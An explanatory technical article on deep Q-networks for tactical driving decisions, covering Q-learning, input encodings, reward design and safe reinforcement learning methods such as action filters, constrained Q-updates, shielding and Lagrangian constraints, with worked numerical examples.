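# Value-based deep reinforcement learning for high-level driving decisions, and how it is kept safe

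## What a Q-network decides in a self-driving car

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that grades each outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Value-based methods estimate how much future reward each available action will bring, then take the action with the highest estimate. When a neural network of several layers produces those estimates, the method is called deep reinforcement learning, and the network is called a deep Q-network (DQN). In self-driving cars, researchers mostly use DQNs to choose manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane, changing to the left lane, speeding up or waiting at a junction.

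### The tactical layer

*Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, 2021) divides a self-driving car's decisions into three levels. The strategic level plans the route. The tactical level chooses manoeuvres that adapt the plan to current traffic, such as changing lane or stopping at an intersection. Separate software at the operational level turns the chosen manoeuvre into a detailed trajectory and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. The car that the learned system drives is called the "ego vehicle" to distinguish it from surrounding traffic.

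*Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at the company Horizon Robotics that follows this division closely. A routing module suggests lanes, a DQN picks the manoeuvre, a planning module draws the path and a control module follows it. Only the DQN learns. The planning module has its own functions for avoiding collisions, so the network never controls the car alone.

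According to Hoel, learning suits high-level decisions because writing a rule by hand for every traffic situation would take enormous effort and invite mistakes, whereas classical methods already handle low-level control well. Hand-written rules did win the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition for driverless cars, but on a closed course with limited traffic. Moghadam and Elkaim (2019), in *A Hierarchical Architecture for Sequential Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, argue that a layered system is more reliable than one network that maps camera images straight to steering angles, because that single mapping has to handle all the uncertainty of the real world. Their evidence comes from a simple two-dimensional game, so this is more an engineering judgement than a finding.

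The network chooses from a short list of manoeuvres. Moghadam and Elkaim use left, stay and right. Hoel tried the same three with a conventional controller setting the speed, and then a set of six that adds gentle acceleration, gentle braking and hard braking. The Farama Foundation's *Actions*, part of the documentation for the widely used driving simulator highway-env, lists five: lane left, lane right, faster, slower and idle. These change a target lane or target speed, and low-level controllers then steer and accelerate towards the target. Ronecker and Zhu (2023), in *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, use a longer list in which each action gives a trajectory planner a target point, defined by a lane and a distance ahead.

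Q-learning suits a small set of actions because it chooses by comparing the scores of all actions and taking the largest, and it repeats this comparison in every learning step. With three or five actions, it compares only a few numbers, but a continuous steering angle would require a search at every step. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the DQN, which has one output per action, so that a single pass through the network scores every action. The video games in that paper had between 4 and 18 actions, and tactical driving fits at the low end of that range.

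### States, rewards and Q-values

The mathematics starts from a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states S, here the possible traffic situations;
- a set of actions A, the manoeuvres;
- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Real traffic breaks this condition because what happens next also depends on other drivers' intentions, which no sensor measures. The usual remedy is to include a little history in the state. Liu and colleagues, for example, stack the views from the last three time steps.

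The return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by the discount factor once for every step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward about 69 decisions away counts half as much as an immediate one. Ronecker and Zhu use that value with five decisions a second, so a reward's weight halves over about 14 seconds of driving. At one decision a second, this would take more than a minute. How far ahead rewards still influence a manoeuvre therefore depends on both the discount factor and the rate of decisions.

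The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy (the rule for choosing actions) afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, where E denotes the average over possible next states. With the true Q-values, a car could drive optimally by always taking the action with the largest value. It would not need to plan ahead, because each value already includes the discounted future rewards.

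### How the network learns them

Q-learning turns the Bellman equation into a procedure for learning values. It starts with arbitrary values, takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and moves the old value part of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). It learns from samples of what happened, so it needs no model of how traffic behaves.

For small problems, the values fit in a table. Moghadam and Elkaim used one for their game, in which the state is the ego vehicle's lane plus the distance to the nearest car in each lane. After 50,000 training steps, the car got past 99.14% of the other cars without hitting them. Most rows still held only zeros, because training had never reached those combinations of state and action, and a table provides no way to estimate a missing row from its neighbours. The table also grows fast. Five lanes with nine possible distances each give 5 ×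 9⁵, or 295,245, states. A neural network replaces the table and interpolates between similar situations. In the same game, their DQNs drove 100,000 evaluation steps without a collision.

Training a DQN repeats the following cycle, here in the form common in driving research.

1. The network receives the current state and outputs one Q-value per manoeuvre.
2. With probability ε the program picks a manoeuvre at random; otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q-value. This is the ε-greedy strategy, and the random part is exploration. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
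3. The car executes the manoeuvre, and the program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer.
4. The program draws a small random batch of stored transitions and computes a target for each: y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), or simply y = r if the episode ended there.
5. It adjusts the network's weights θ so as to reduce the loss, which is the average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))² over the batch.

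The replay buffer lets the program use each experience many times and keeps the network from training only on consecutive moments, which are very similar. It also prevents a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If going left has the highest score, the newest data come mostly from the left, and training on those data alone can trap the network in a poor solution or make its values diverge.

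The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of a target network, a copy of the main network that lags behind it. Without this copy, every update to the main network would also shift the target of that update. Hoel keeps the copy fixed for a number of steps and then refreshes it. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, instead move it one ten-thousandth of the way towards the main network at each step. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to select ones that are too high, so Huegle and colleagues train two pairs of networks and use the lower prediction for the target.

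A worked update makes this concrete. One row of Moghadam and Elkaim's finished table gives 7.84 for left, 8.11 for stay and 9.61 for right. The reward in their game is +1 for each step without a collision and −1 for a collision, and the discount factor is 0.9, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose the car was in some earlier state, stayed in its lane, received +1 and arrived in the state with those three values. Suppose also that the old estimate for staying was 9.00. Then:

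- target: 1 + 0.9 × 9.61 = 9.65
- error: 9.65 − 9.00 = 0.65
- squared loss: 0.42

With their learning rate of 0.1, the table entry would rise from 9.00 to 9.06. A DQN would adjust its weights slightly to raise the score, which would also change its scores for similar situations and for the other manoeuvres. If the car had crashed instead, the target would have been −1 and the error −10, so the table entry would have dropped to 8.00.

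Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the best-scored behaviour even when the data come from different behaviour. A DQN can therefore learn entirely from a fixed batch of old driving data. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) trained all their agents on the same 500,000 transitions, which a randomly exploring policy had collected beforehand.

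### What the network receives as input

Most tactical DQNs take the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as input, not camera images. A perception system, or a simulator in its place, supplies these values, and the designer decides how to arrange them.

The simplest input is a list of fixed length. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) give their networks 29 numbers. Five describe the ego vehicle's position, speed and heading, and five more do the same for each of four neighbours, the cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the adjacent one. The last four are the current lane, the target lane, the desired speed and a flag for being close to the lane boundary. If a neighbour is missing, a virtual car at the edge of the sensor range fills its slot. Huegle and colleagues tested a larger list of 43 numbers, with room for 20 cars.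 Any such list leaves out cars that have no slot, so a car two lanes over that is about to merge into the same gap may be within sensor range and still absent from the input.

An occupancy grid divides a top-down view of the road into cells and marks which ones contain a vehicle. Huegle and colleagues used a grid of 80 × 5 cells and also recorded the vehicle's relative speed in each occupied cell. The Farama Foundation shows a highway-env configuration with 5-metre cells covering a square 55 metres wide. Smaller cells represent distances more precisely but require more computation, nearly all of it for empty road.

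A set encoder takes a list of any length. In the version called Deep Sets, one small network φ processes each vehicle separately, the results are added up, and a second network ρ processes the sum:

Ψ(X) = ρ( φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ) )

Addition gives the same answer in any order, so the order in which the sensors list the cars cannot affect the decision. Hoel gets the same property by applying identical weights to every vehicle and then keeping only the maximum of each feature. This greatly reduces what the network has to learn, because eight cars can be listed in 40,320 different orders, and an ordinary network has to learn separately that each one describes the same scene.

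This choice affects safety as well as speed of learning. With the six-action menu, Hoel's order-independent network completed every test episode on a simulated one-way highway without a collision, while an ordinary fully connected network did so in 86% of episodes. Huegle and colleagues compared the reward agents collected with each input in scenes unlike those in training. On a ring road with 30 vehicles, Deep Sets scored 215.5 after training on all scenes and 213.9 after training only on scenes with at most six cars in range. With the same restriction, the score fell from 201.6 to 187.3 with the fixed list and from 203.2 to 179.6 with the grid. The advantage of Deep Sets shrank in dense traffic, where there is little room to overtake and all the methods drove at similar speeds. More information does not always help, since Ronecker and Zhu found that an agent with a limited view did better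 than one with the full state in scenes with only two other cars.

### Rewards and the pace of decisions

The reward usually pays for speed. Huegle and colleagues use

r = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired − p

where p is 0.01 for a lane change and 0 otherwise. A car that wants to travel at 30 m/s and is stuck at 24 m/s earns 0.8 per step. The price of changing lane equals the loss from driving 0.3 m/s too slowly for a single step, so it deters only pointless changes. The formula contains no term for collisions. A separate safety module prevents those, and if the network picks an unsafe lane change the car simply stays in its lane. (Swapping a forbidden action for a permitted one like this is action replacement.)

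Where no such module exists, the reward also has to account for safety. The Farama Foundation gives the typical reward for highway-env as a speed term minus a collision term, each with its own coefficient. According to the foundation's *Highway*, the speed reward by default grows linearly between 20 and 30 m/s, and a collision subtracts 1. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) object to treating safety only as a collision penalty, since this ignores the risk that builds up beforehand. Such a penalty gives the same reward whether the car cuts in with half a metre to spare or thirty metres.

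More detailed rewards need more tuning. Liu and colleagues combine six terms, including −1.0 for collision risk, −1.0 for running a red light, −0.4 for changing lane and +0.1 for speed. Their penalty for driving in the oncoming lane grows with the time spent there, because with a small constant penalty the car may overtake and then fail to return to its lane, and with a large one it never overtakes.

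The interval between decisions runs from a fifth of a second in Ronecker and Zhu's system to two seconds in Kalweit and colleagues'. Hoel and the default settings of highway-env both use one second. At 30 m/s the car covers 30 metres in that time, and the lower layers must handle anything that happens before the next decision. Deciding more often can cause errors, because the meaning of an action can change while the car is carrying it out. Liu and colleagues note that "change to the right lane" refers to a different lane once the car has crossed the marking, so repeating the command may send the car one lane too far. They issue the command once and follow it with empty actions, but allow shorter pauses after lane keeping so the car can still react to events.

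### Simulators

Three simulators recur in this research. SUMO is an open-source simulator of whole traffic flows, with models of how drivers follow one another and change lane. Huegle and colleagues used it to simulate a circular three-lane highway, 1,000 metres long, with varied driving styles. Highway-env is a small Python package whose default scene has four lanes, 50 vehicles and episodes of 40 seconds. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula by which they keep to a desired speed on an open road and maintain a gap behind any car in front. CARLA simulates a three-dimensional world with detailed vehicle motion.

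A richer simulator does not always mean a harder test of perception. Yan and colleagues use CARLA, but they read the exact state of every vehicle directly from the simulator and their only sensor detects collisions, so their results concern decisions made with perfect information.

### Safe action sets and four ways to impose a rule

Any attempt to restrict a DQN needs a statement of what is allowed. Kalweit and colleagues give each rule k a cost function c(s, a) and a limit β. The safe action set contains the actions that respect every limit:

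S(s) = { a in A : c_k(s, a) ≤ β_k for every rule k }

For collision safety, the cost is 1 if a traffic prediction indicates that the manoeuvre is unsafe and 0 if not, and the limit is 0. Rules that have little to do with danger can take the same form. One rule used by Kalweit and colleagues requires the car to move right when it could drive there for more than ten seconds at its desired speed before catching up with another vehicle. Another permits at most two lane changes in ten seconds. "Safe" therefore means only "permitted by the stated rules", and the label is only as reliable as the rules and the predictions behind them. Rules can also conflict and leave no permitted manoeuvre, so Kalweit and colleagues rank collision safety above the other rules and treat driving straight on as always safe, relying on a low-level controller to keep the distance to the car in front.

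A DQN can be made to respect such a set in four main ways, two of which change the training objective. A reward penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the car breaks a rule, and otherwise leaves Q-learning unchanged. The designer has to make the penalty large enough to discourage violations without making the car too cautious, and the car can still learn to break a rule when the reward for going faster exceeds the penalty.

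The Lagrangian method starts from a constrained Markov decision process, in which the car must maximise reward while keeping its expected costs below set limits. It also subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward, but the training program adjusts the weight, raising it while costs exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. The limit therefore holds on average, but not necessarily at each moment.

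The other two ways restrict which actions the network can choose. One is a filter that leaves training unchanged and, at decision time, picks the safe action with the highest Q-value. Liu and colleagues use a few simple rules as the filter, arguing that noise in the input can trigger a bad action even after good training. However, the Q-values are still computed as if the car could later take actions that the filter will forbid, which can make the filtered policy worse than it needs to be.

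A constrained Q-update takes the maximum in the learning target only over actions permitted in the next state. In the worked example, if a rule forbade moving right in the next state, the target would be 1 + 0.9 × 8.11 = 8.30 instead of 9.65, so the update would lower the estimate of 9.00 instead of raising it.

Yan and colleagues call the first pair soft constraints and the second pair hard constraints. They note that soft constraints can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions change. Hard constraints block dangerous actions entirely, provided the check identifies them correctly.

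### Trial and error

All four methods address a difficulty inherent in Q-learning. The algorithm has no model of traffic, so it cannot predict that an untried lane change would end in a crash unless its data include that outcome or something close to it.

Even at the cautious end of training, with ε at 0.1, a program that chooses among three manoeuvres once a second makes a random choice about every ten seconds. Two out of three random choices are lane changes, so it makes an arbitrary lane change roughly every 15 seconds. At the start, when ε is 1, every decision is random. One crash may not be enough to change what the program prefers. In the worked example, a collision lowered the score for staying from 9.00 to 8.00, which would still beat an alternative worth 7.84, so the preference would change only after a second collision. Hoel's six-action agent needed about 400,000 decisions before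 it could complete all its test episodes without a collision, which is some 110 hours of driving at one decision a second. Nobody could train a car this way on a public road, and Yan and colleagues call trial-and-error exploration "fundamentally at odds" with safety-critical use.

Running the trials in a simulator avoids the physical harm, but the network's scores are reliable only for situations like those the simulator produced. In other situations, the network still scores every manoeuvre and selects the one with the highest score, even though the scores may be wrong.

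Huegle and colleagues trained their network on a fixed batch of data, collected by a policy that changed lanes at random but only when SUMO's safety module allowed it. Their reward had no collision term. A network trained this way learns which lane is faster but almost nothing about which lane changes would cause a crash, so all the protection comes from the safety module. Hoel considers it an open question whether a learning-based method can guarantee safety, and assumes that a separate safety layer monitors every decision of the agents in the thesis.

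## Proofs about where the safety rule enters learning

A filter applied at decision time can block every forbidden manoeuvre and still make the car perform worse than it could under the same rule, because the network learned its action values without the rule.

### A counterexample with three outcomes

Kalweit and colleagues proved the point with a decision problem small enough to solve by hand. The car starts at a fork. The upper branch leads to a junction with two exits. One exit passes through a forbidden state and ends with a reward of 3, and the other avoids that state and ends with a reward of 1. The lower branch has no junction and ends with a reward of 2. All other steps earn 0, and the discount factor is 1. The highest total reward the car can earn without breaking the rule is therefore 2.

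Ordinary Q-learning does not use the rule. It scores the exits at 3 and 1, so the upper branch gets max(3, 1) = 3 and the lower branch gets 2. Without any check, the car takes the upper branch, enters the forbidden state and collects 3.

A filter added at decision time removes nothing at the fork, because neither branch enters the forbidden state immediately. The car therefore takes the upper branch again. At the junction, the filter removes the exit worth 3 and leaves only the exit worth 1, so the car ends with 1 when the other branch would have given it 2. The filter works correctly at every step, but it has nothing to remove until after the car has chosen its branch.

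Once the forbidden reward exceeds 2, its size makes no difference. The loss then depends on the permitted exit from the junction. If that exit gave −10, the loss from the filter would be 12. If the forbidden exit gave only 1.5, the car would take the lower branch anyway and the filter would cause no loss. Kalweit and colleagues therefore state only that the filter is not guaranteed to give the best safe policy.

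The same structure can arise on a motorway. Suppose the ego vehicle is behind a lorry in the right lane, both travelling at 25 m/s, and has to leave at the next exit. There is a 40-metre gap ahead of the lorry. If the car overtakes and moves into the gap, it leaves the motorway early (worth 3). If it stays behind the lorry, it leaves a little later (worth 2). If it moves left and cannot get back, it misses the exit (worth 1). The rule requires one second of distance to the vehicles ahead and behind after a lane change, which is 25 metres on each side, so a five-metre car would need a gap of 55 metres.

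The left lane is empty, so the rule allows the first move. A network trained without the rule scores the move left at 3, because in simulation the car has squeezed many times into gaps that the rule forbids. The car moves left, the filter blocks its return, and the car misses the exit.

### Putting the rule into the update

The constrained Q-update changes one term of Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over a′ in S(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

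Here α is the learning rate and S(s′) is the safe action set in the next state. At the junction, the update counts only the exit worth 1. When this value reaches the fork, the lower branch is worth 2 and the other is worth 1, so the car takes the lower branch and gets the best result the rule allows. On the motorway, moving left now scores 1, so the car stays behind the lorry.

The table may still hold a 3 for the forbidden exit if the training data include trips through it. That entry is harmless because no target or decision uses it, so the data can come from a policy that broke the rule.

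In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) give the same target for a DQN with action masking. They also mask exploration, so random choices come only from the permitted actions.

If the safe action set depends only on the state, deleting the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions in some states, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies. The proof relies on the fact that if no Q-value changes by more than δ, the maximum over a fixed set of actions cannot change by more than δ. Each full round of updates, averaged over possible next states, therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

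The proof also assumes a finite number of states, infinitely many updates of every permitted action, learning rates that shrink suitably, and at least one permitted action in every state. Kalweit and colleagues' rules meet the last condition because they always permit driving straight on. A neural network does not satisfy the proof's assumptions because each update also changes the values of other states. Restricting the maximum to permitted actions therefore removes a known error from a DQN but does not guarantee convergence.

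A reward penalty can also correct the choice at the fork. If entering the forbidden state carries a penalty of P, its exit is worth 3 − P, and the value of the upper branch falls below 2 once P exceeds 1.

| Method | Upper branch | Lower branch | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no rule | 3 | 2 | Breaks the rule, collects 3 |
| Filter at decision time | 3 | 2 | Obeys, collects 1 |
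| Constrained Q-update | 1 | 2 | Obeys, collects 2 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Breaks the rule, collects 3 and pays 0.5 |
| Penalty of 5 | 1 | 2 | Obeys, collects 2 |

When the learned values are stored in a table, the penalty can be infinite, but the agent still has to enter the forbidden state to discover it, whereas the constrained update uses the rule from the start. In a larger version of the example with ten tempting branches, Kalweit and colleagues needed up to 90% fewer samples with the constrained update. They also warn that an infinite penalty can make a neural network's training unstable.

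### Training with the check switched on

Action replacement can also run during training. The designer must then choose which of the two actions to record in the replay buffer when the check overrules a proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record. To see how they differ, suppose that at the junction the learner proposes the forbidden exit, and the check sends the car through the permitted one, where it earns a reward of 1.

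One option is to store the proposed action. The record is then "forbidden exit, reward 1", and the score of the forbidden exit settles at 1. With the ordinary maximum over all actions, the upper branch is worth max(1, 1) = 1, so the car learns to take the lower branch. A check applied only to outputs therefore need not lead to worse decisions, provided that the learned values reflect it. The score of 1 is now the value of proposing the forbidden exit and having the check intervene, not the value of taking that exit, so the same check has to stay on after training.

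Another option is to store the executed action, here as "permitted exit, reward 1". This accurately records what the car did, and Krasowski and colleagues suggest that it may suit off-policy methods such as Q-learning. But the forbidden exit never gets a record, so its score keeps its initial value. If the table starts at 0, the maximum at the junction is max(0, 1) = 1, which is correct. If it starts at 5, the upper branch appears to be worth 5. The car takes that branch, proposes the forbidden exit, takes the permitted one instead and earns 1. This only adds another record for the permitted exit, so further training never corrects the 5.

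Starting action values at zero can be optimistic. If every second of driving gives a reward of −1, all true values are negative, and a value still at its initial zero is higher than all of them. In a DQN, each update to the shared weights also changes the values of actions that never appear in the data, and the maximum then tends to pick those that have drifted upwards. The constrained Q-update can correct this because it leaves forbidden actions out of the maximum, whereas a filter at the junction acts after the false value has already reached the fork. A program that stores executed actions should therefore also exclude forbidden actions when it computes its targets.

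Another option is to store the proposed action with a penalty for the correction. With a penalty of 0.5, the forbidden exit scores 0.5 and the permitted exit scores 1. The upper branch is still worth 1, and the car still takes the lower branch. The penalty does make the car prefer to propose the permitted exit, which otherwise ties with the forbidden one.

Such ties matter more in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies actor-critic methods, in which one network outputs a continuous action, such as a steering angle, and a second network scores it. A safety check moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Several unsafe actions can be moved to the same safe action and earn the same return, so the score does not change between them and the first network has no gradient to learn from in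 that direction. A Q-network compares scores directly, so a tie between a forbidden action and its replacement does no harm while the check is on.

Markgraf and colleagues point out that a correction penalty changes the learning objective. With a fixed menu of manoeuvres, it need not change the best policy, because if the best permitted manoeuvre is on the menu, the learner can propose it directly and avoid the penalty. The penalty can change the best policy when the replacement is not on the menu. Krasowski and colleagues note that a fail-safe controller may use such an action, for example a braking force between the available steps. Suppose a third branch ended with 2.5 but always involved one such correction. A penalty of 1 would reduce it to 1.5, so the car would choose the lower branch and lose 0.5 because of a penalty it could not avoid on the third.

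The remaining option is to store two records, a penalised one for the proposed action and an ordinary one for the executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extends this by letting the learner submit a ranked list of actions. The shield, a check computed in advance from a formal rule and a model of the surroundings, executes the first permitted action on the list. If all three actions on a list are forbidden, the program can make four updates from one step, one for each forbidden action and one for the action executed instead. The shield has to stay on whether the program punishes a corrected proposal or credits it with the reward, because punishment makes a forbidden action unattractive but does not guarantee that the final policy will never choose it.

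### When the learned values match the check

Storing the proposed action amounts to learning in an altered world. Krasowski and colleagues write the change out. A permitted action keeps its usual transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) and reward r(s, a). Every forbidden action gets an average over the possible replacements ã:

T_r(s, s′) = Σ π_r(ã | s) · T(s, ã, s′)

r_r(s) = Σ π_r(ã | s) · r(s, ã)

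Here π_r(ã | s) is the probability that the check picks ã. If the junction had a second permitted exit worth 0, and the check chose between the two permitted exits with equal probability, proposing the forbidden exit would be worth 0.5. The learner would then prefer to propose the exit worth 1, even with no penalty for proposing the forbidden one.

Alshiekh and colleagues use this altered process to show that a learner keeps its convergence guarantee under a shield. Their argument assumes that the replacement probabilities stay constant over time. It also assumes that the learner observes the shield's internal state, unless the current traffic situation already determines it. For example, a shield might keep a count of recent lane changes. If the network's input lacks this count, the shield will sometimes allow "change left" and sometimes overrule it for the same input. The network then learns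 an average value that is too high just after a lane change and too low at other times.

Convergence within the altered world would be a poor consolation if that world offered less reward than the rule requires. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. They begin with a set of failure states that must never occur. Some other states are already lost, such as ten metres from a wall at 30 m/s. The maximal safe set is the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the car forever without failure. A perfect check has two properties:

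- whatever the learner proposes, the executed action keeps the car in the maximal safe set with certainty;
- if the proposed action already does so, the check leaves it alone.

Oh and colleagues show that a car that starts in the safe set stays there throughout training, however badly the learner behaves. They also show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes converges in an environment with the safety check. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in that environment is also within ε of the best safe policy in the original environment, as long as the same check remains in place.

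The best returns are equal because the same returns are achievable in both settings. Running any policy through the check turns it into a safe policy and earns that safe policy's return, while a policy that is already safe passes through unchanged and keeps its own return. Markgraf and colleagues prove a related equivalence for continuous actions, showing that the optimal values are the same whether the check is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy.

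The theorem covers the return after learning has converged, but not how long convergence takes. It assumes bounded rewards and traffic whose behaviour does not change over time. The perfect check is the hardest assumption to meet. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method of computing one does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and even a modest highway scene has more. They therefore approximate the check in their experiments.

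Using the same check in training and on the road matters as much as the quality of the check. If the car trains under a loose check that allows the exit worth 3 and then drives under a strict one, the counterexample recurs and the car ends with 1.

### Losses from the values and losses from the check

A car with a safety check can perform poorly for two unrelated reasons. Its values may not reflect the check, as in the counterexample. Or the check may forbid actions that are in fact safe, which is conservatism. Krasowski and colleagues separate the actions that a check can verify from those that are truly safe:

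verified actions ⊆ truly safe actions ⊆ all actions

A sound check never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe action that it cannot prove safe. In the extreme case, they note, the agent would perform only trivial safe actions, such as standing at the roadside forever.

The total loss splits into two parts. Let V_safe be the best return with all truly safe actions, V_permitted the best return with the actions that the check allows, and V_filter the return of a filter at decision time. Then:

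V_safe − V_filter = (V_safe − V_permitted) + (V_permitted − V_filter)

If the forbidden state in the counterexample was harmless but the check failed to prove it, the check's conservatism lowers the return from 3 to 2, and the mismatched values lower it from 2 to 1. The constrained Q-update recovers only the second loss. Recovering the first requires a better check, such as one that can prove that a 40-metre gap is long enough.

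Changing the check can even move the two losses in opposite directions. If a stricter check forbade the upper branch altogether, a filter at decision time would send the car down the lower branch, for a return of 2. Relaxing the check to allow the upper branch again would reduce the return to 1, even though the relaxed check is just as safe. With exact values from the constrained Q-update, a more permissive check can never lower the return. Poor driving under a filter is therefore weak evidence that the rule is too strict. Retraining with the rule in the targets is the fairer test, though the network's ordinary learning errors will remain.

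### Limits on average cost

In symbols, a constrained Markov decision process with cost c and limit d poses this problem:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

The Lagrangian method gives each unit of expected cost a price λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] − λ ( E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] − d )

Training alternates between improving the policy π at the current price and adjusting the price.

Suppose the counterexample limits the expected number of entries into the forbidden state to 0.05 per episode. The best policy within this limit enters the forbidden state in 5% of episodes and takes the lower branch in the rest. Its average return is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.05, compared with 2 under a hard rule. The policy exactly meets the constraint, even though it still commits violations. If the constraint is written as a penalty λ for each violation, the matching value is λ = 1, where both routes score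 2. A Q-network that always takes the highest-scoring action cannot produce the 5% mix. It always enters the forbidden state when λ is just below 1 and never does when λ is just above 1, so training can swing between the two behaviors.

If each crash has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.001 per episode allows one crash in a thousand episodes. Discounting loosens the limit further. With a factor of 0.99, a crash 100 decisions ahead counts as 0.37 of a crash. Oh and colleagues reject this formulation for catastrophic failures because it permits rare failures on individual trips. A limit of zero would rule them out, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are always zero. But the measured cost could then never fall below the limit, so λ could rise but never decrease.

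Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, raise the same objection for self-driving cars and add that a limit on expected cost does little for the car's safety while it is still training. They keep the long-term limit and add a short-term one: the next n states must all be feasible, as judged by speed limits, time to collision and heading. Each constraint has its own weight:

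L = J − λ_long (C − b) − λ_short · B

J is the expected reward, C the expected cost, b the cost limit, and B the output of a network trained to be positive when the next n states leave the feasible region. The short-term constraint makes the training signal respond to danger on individual stretches of road, but it is not a hard rule, because it still acts as a penalty and B is a learned estimate. The method outputs steering and acceleration, so it cannot be applied directly to choosing from a set of manoeuvres.

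With a fixed penalty, the size needed depends on how rare the crash is. Take a manoeuvre that gains 0.5 and causes a crash with probability 0.001. Its expected benefit with a crash penalty P is

0.5 − 0.001 × P

which is negative only if P exceeds 500. The default in highway-env is only 1. A crash may also end the episode and forfeit future reward. With at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, this adds no more than about 100 to the effective penalty, so P would still have to exceed 400.

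Large penalties also cause problems. A learner that tries the manoeuvre 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no crash, in which case the penalty has no effect on what it learns. With a penalty of 500, a crash record has a squared error of about 250,000, compared with around 1 or less for ordinary records, so it dominates the batch. The same penalty rules out a manoeuvre with a gain of 0.01 if the estimated crash probability is above 1 in 50,000, and a network's estimates are unlikely to be that precise.

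Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, apply the Lagrangian idea to a DQN and call their method SafeDQN. Changing λ during training is awkward with a replay buffer, because old records contain rewards computed at old prices. Storing reward and cost separately solves only part of the problem, since a single network's estimates would still be wrong after every price change. SafeDQN therefore trains one network for reward and another for cost, with the targets

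y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

y_C = c + γ · min Q_C(s′, a′)

and picks the action with the highest Q − λQ_C. (Schmidt and colleagues print a plus sign there, but a positive cost has to be subtracted, as in their formula for penalised rewards.) Every 2,000 steps, λ changes by the average violation cost per episode minus a threshold of 0.001. It starts at 100, and an update without violations lowers it by only 0.001.

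Estimating reward and cost separately makes each action's predicted risk visible, but it also brings back the counterexample. The reward network scores the upper branch at 3, based on taking the exit worth 3, while the cost network gives the same branch a cost of 0, based on taking the safe exit. No single policy can achieve both, because the two estimates depend on different exits. The combined score is still 3 whatever the value of λ, so the car takes the upper branch. At the junction, the forbidden exit scores 3 − λ and the permitted exit scores 1. If λ is above 2, the car takes the permitted exit and ends with 1, as it did with the filter.

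Schmidt and colleagues also tried a variant in which both targets use the action with the best combined score. With λ above 1, that variant finds the lower branch. They preferred the separate targets because these are simpler and the more complicated objectives did not improve results in their tests.

The method that Kalweit and colleagues label Lagrangian in their comparison uses fixed weights and adds λQ² to the loss for each forbidden action in the data. For the exit worth 3, the loss (3 − Q)² + λQ² is smallest at Q = 3/(1 + λ), so the upper branch falls below 2 once λ exceeds 0.5. But the extra term pulls scores towards zero from either side, so if all values were negative, it would make forbidden actions look better.

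### Rules that cover several steps

Some rules concern a sequence of decisions. A limit of two lane changes in ten seconds cannot be judged from one action alone. Kalweit and colleagues handle it by predicting how many lane changes the current policy will make over the next H decisions. They set j = 1 for a lane change and j = 0 otherwise, and build the prediction up one step at a time:

J₁(s, a) = j

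J_h(s, a) = j + J_{h−1}(s′, a*)

where a* is the permitted action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Their car decides every two seconds, so H = 5 covers ten seconds, and an action is permitted if J₅ ≤ 2. Suppose the car would move left now, keep its lane, move right, keep its lane and move left again. Then J₅ = 3 and the rule forbids the first move. The same network estimates these counts and the Q-values through separate outputs.

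Because the horizon is finite, the sum needs no discounting and the limit is a number of lane changes. Kalweit and colleagues also tried a version that permits an optional lane change only if the expected gain in speed over ten seconds is at least 0.25 m/s. Schmidt and colleagues object that no fixed horizon is safe, since an action can lead to a violation much later. This objection is stronger for collisions than for a comfort rule defined over ten seconds.

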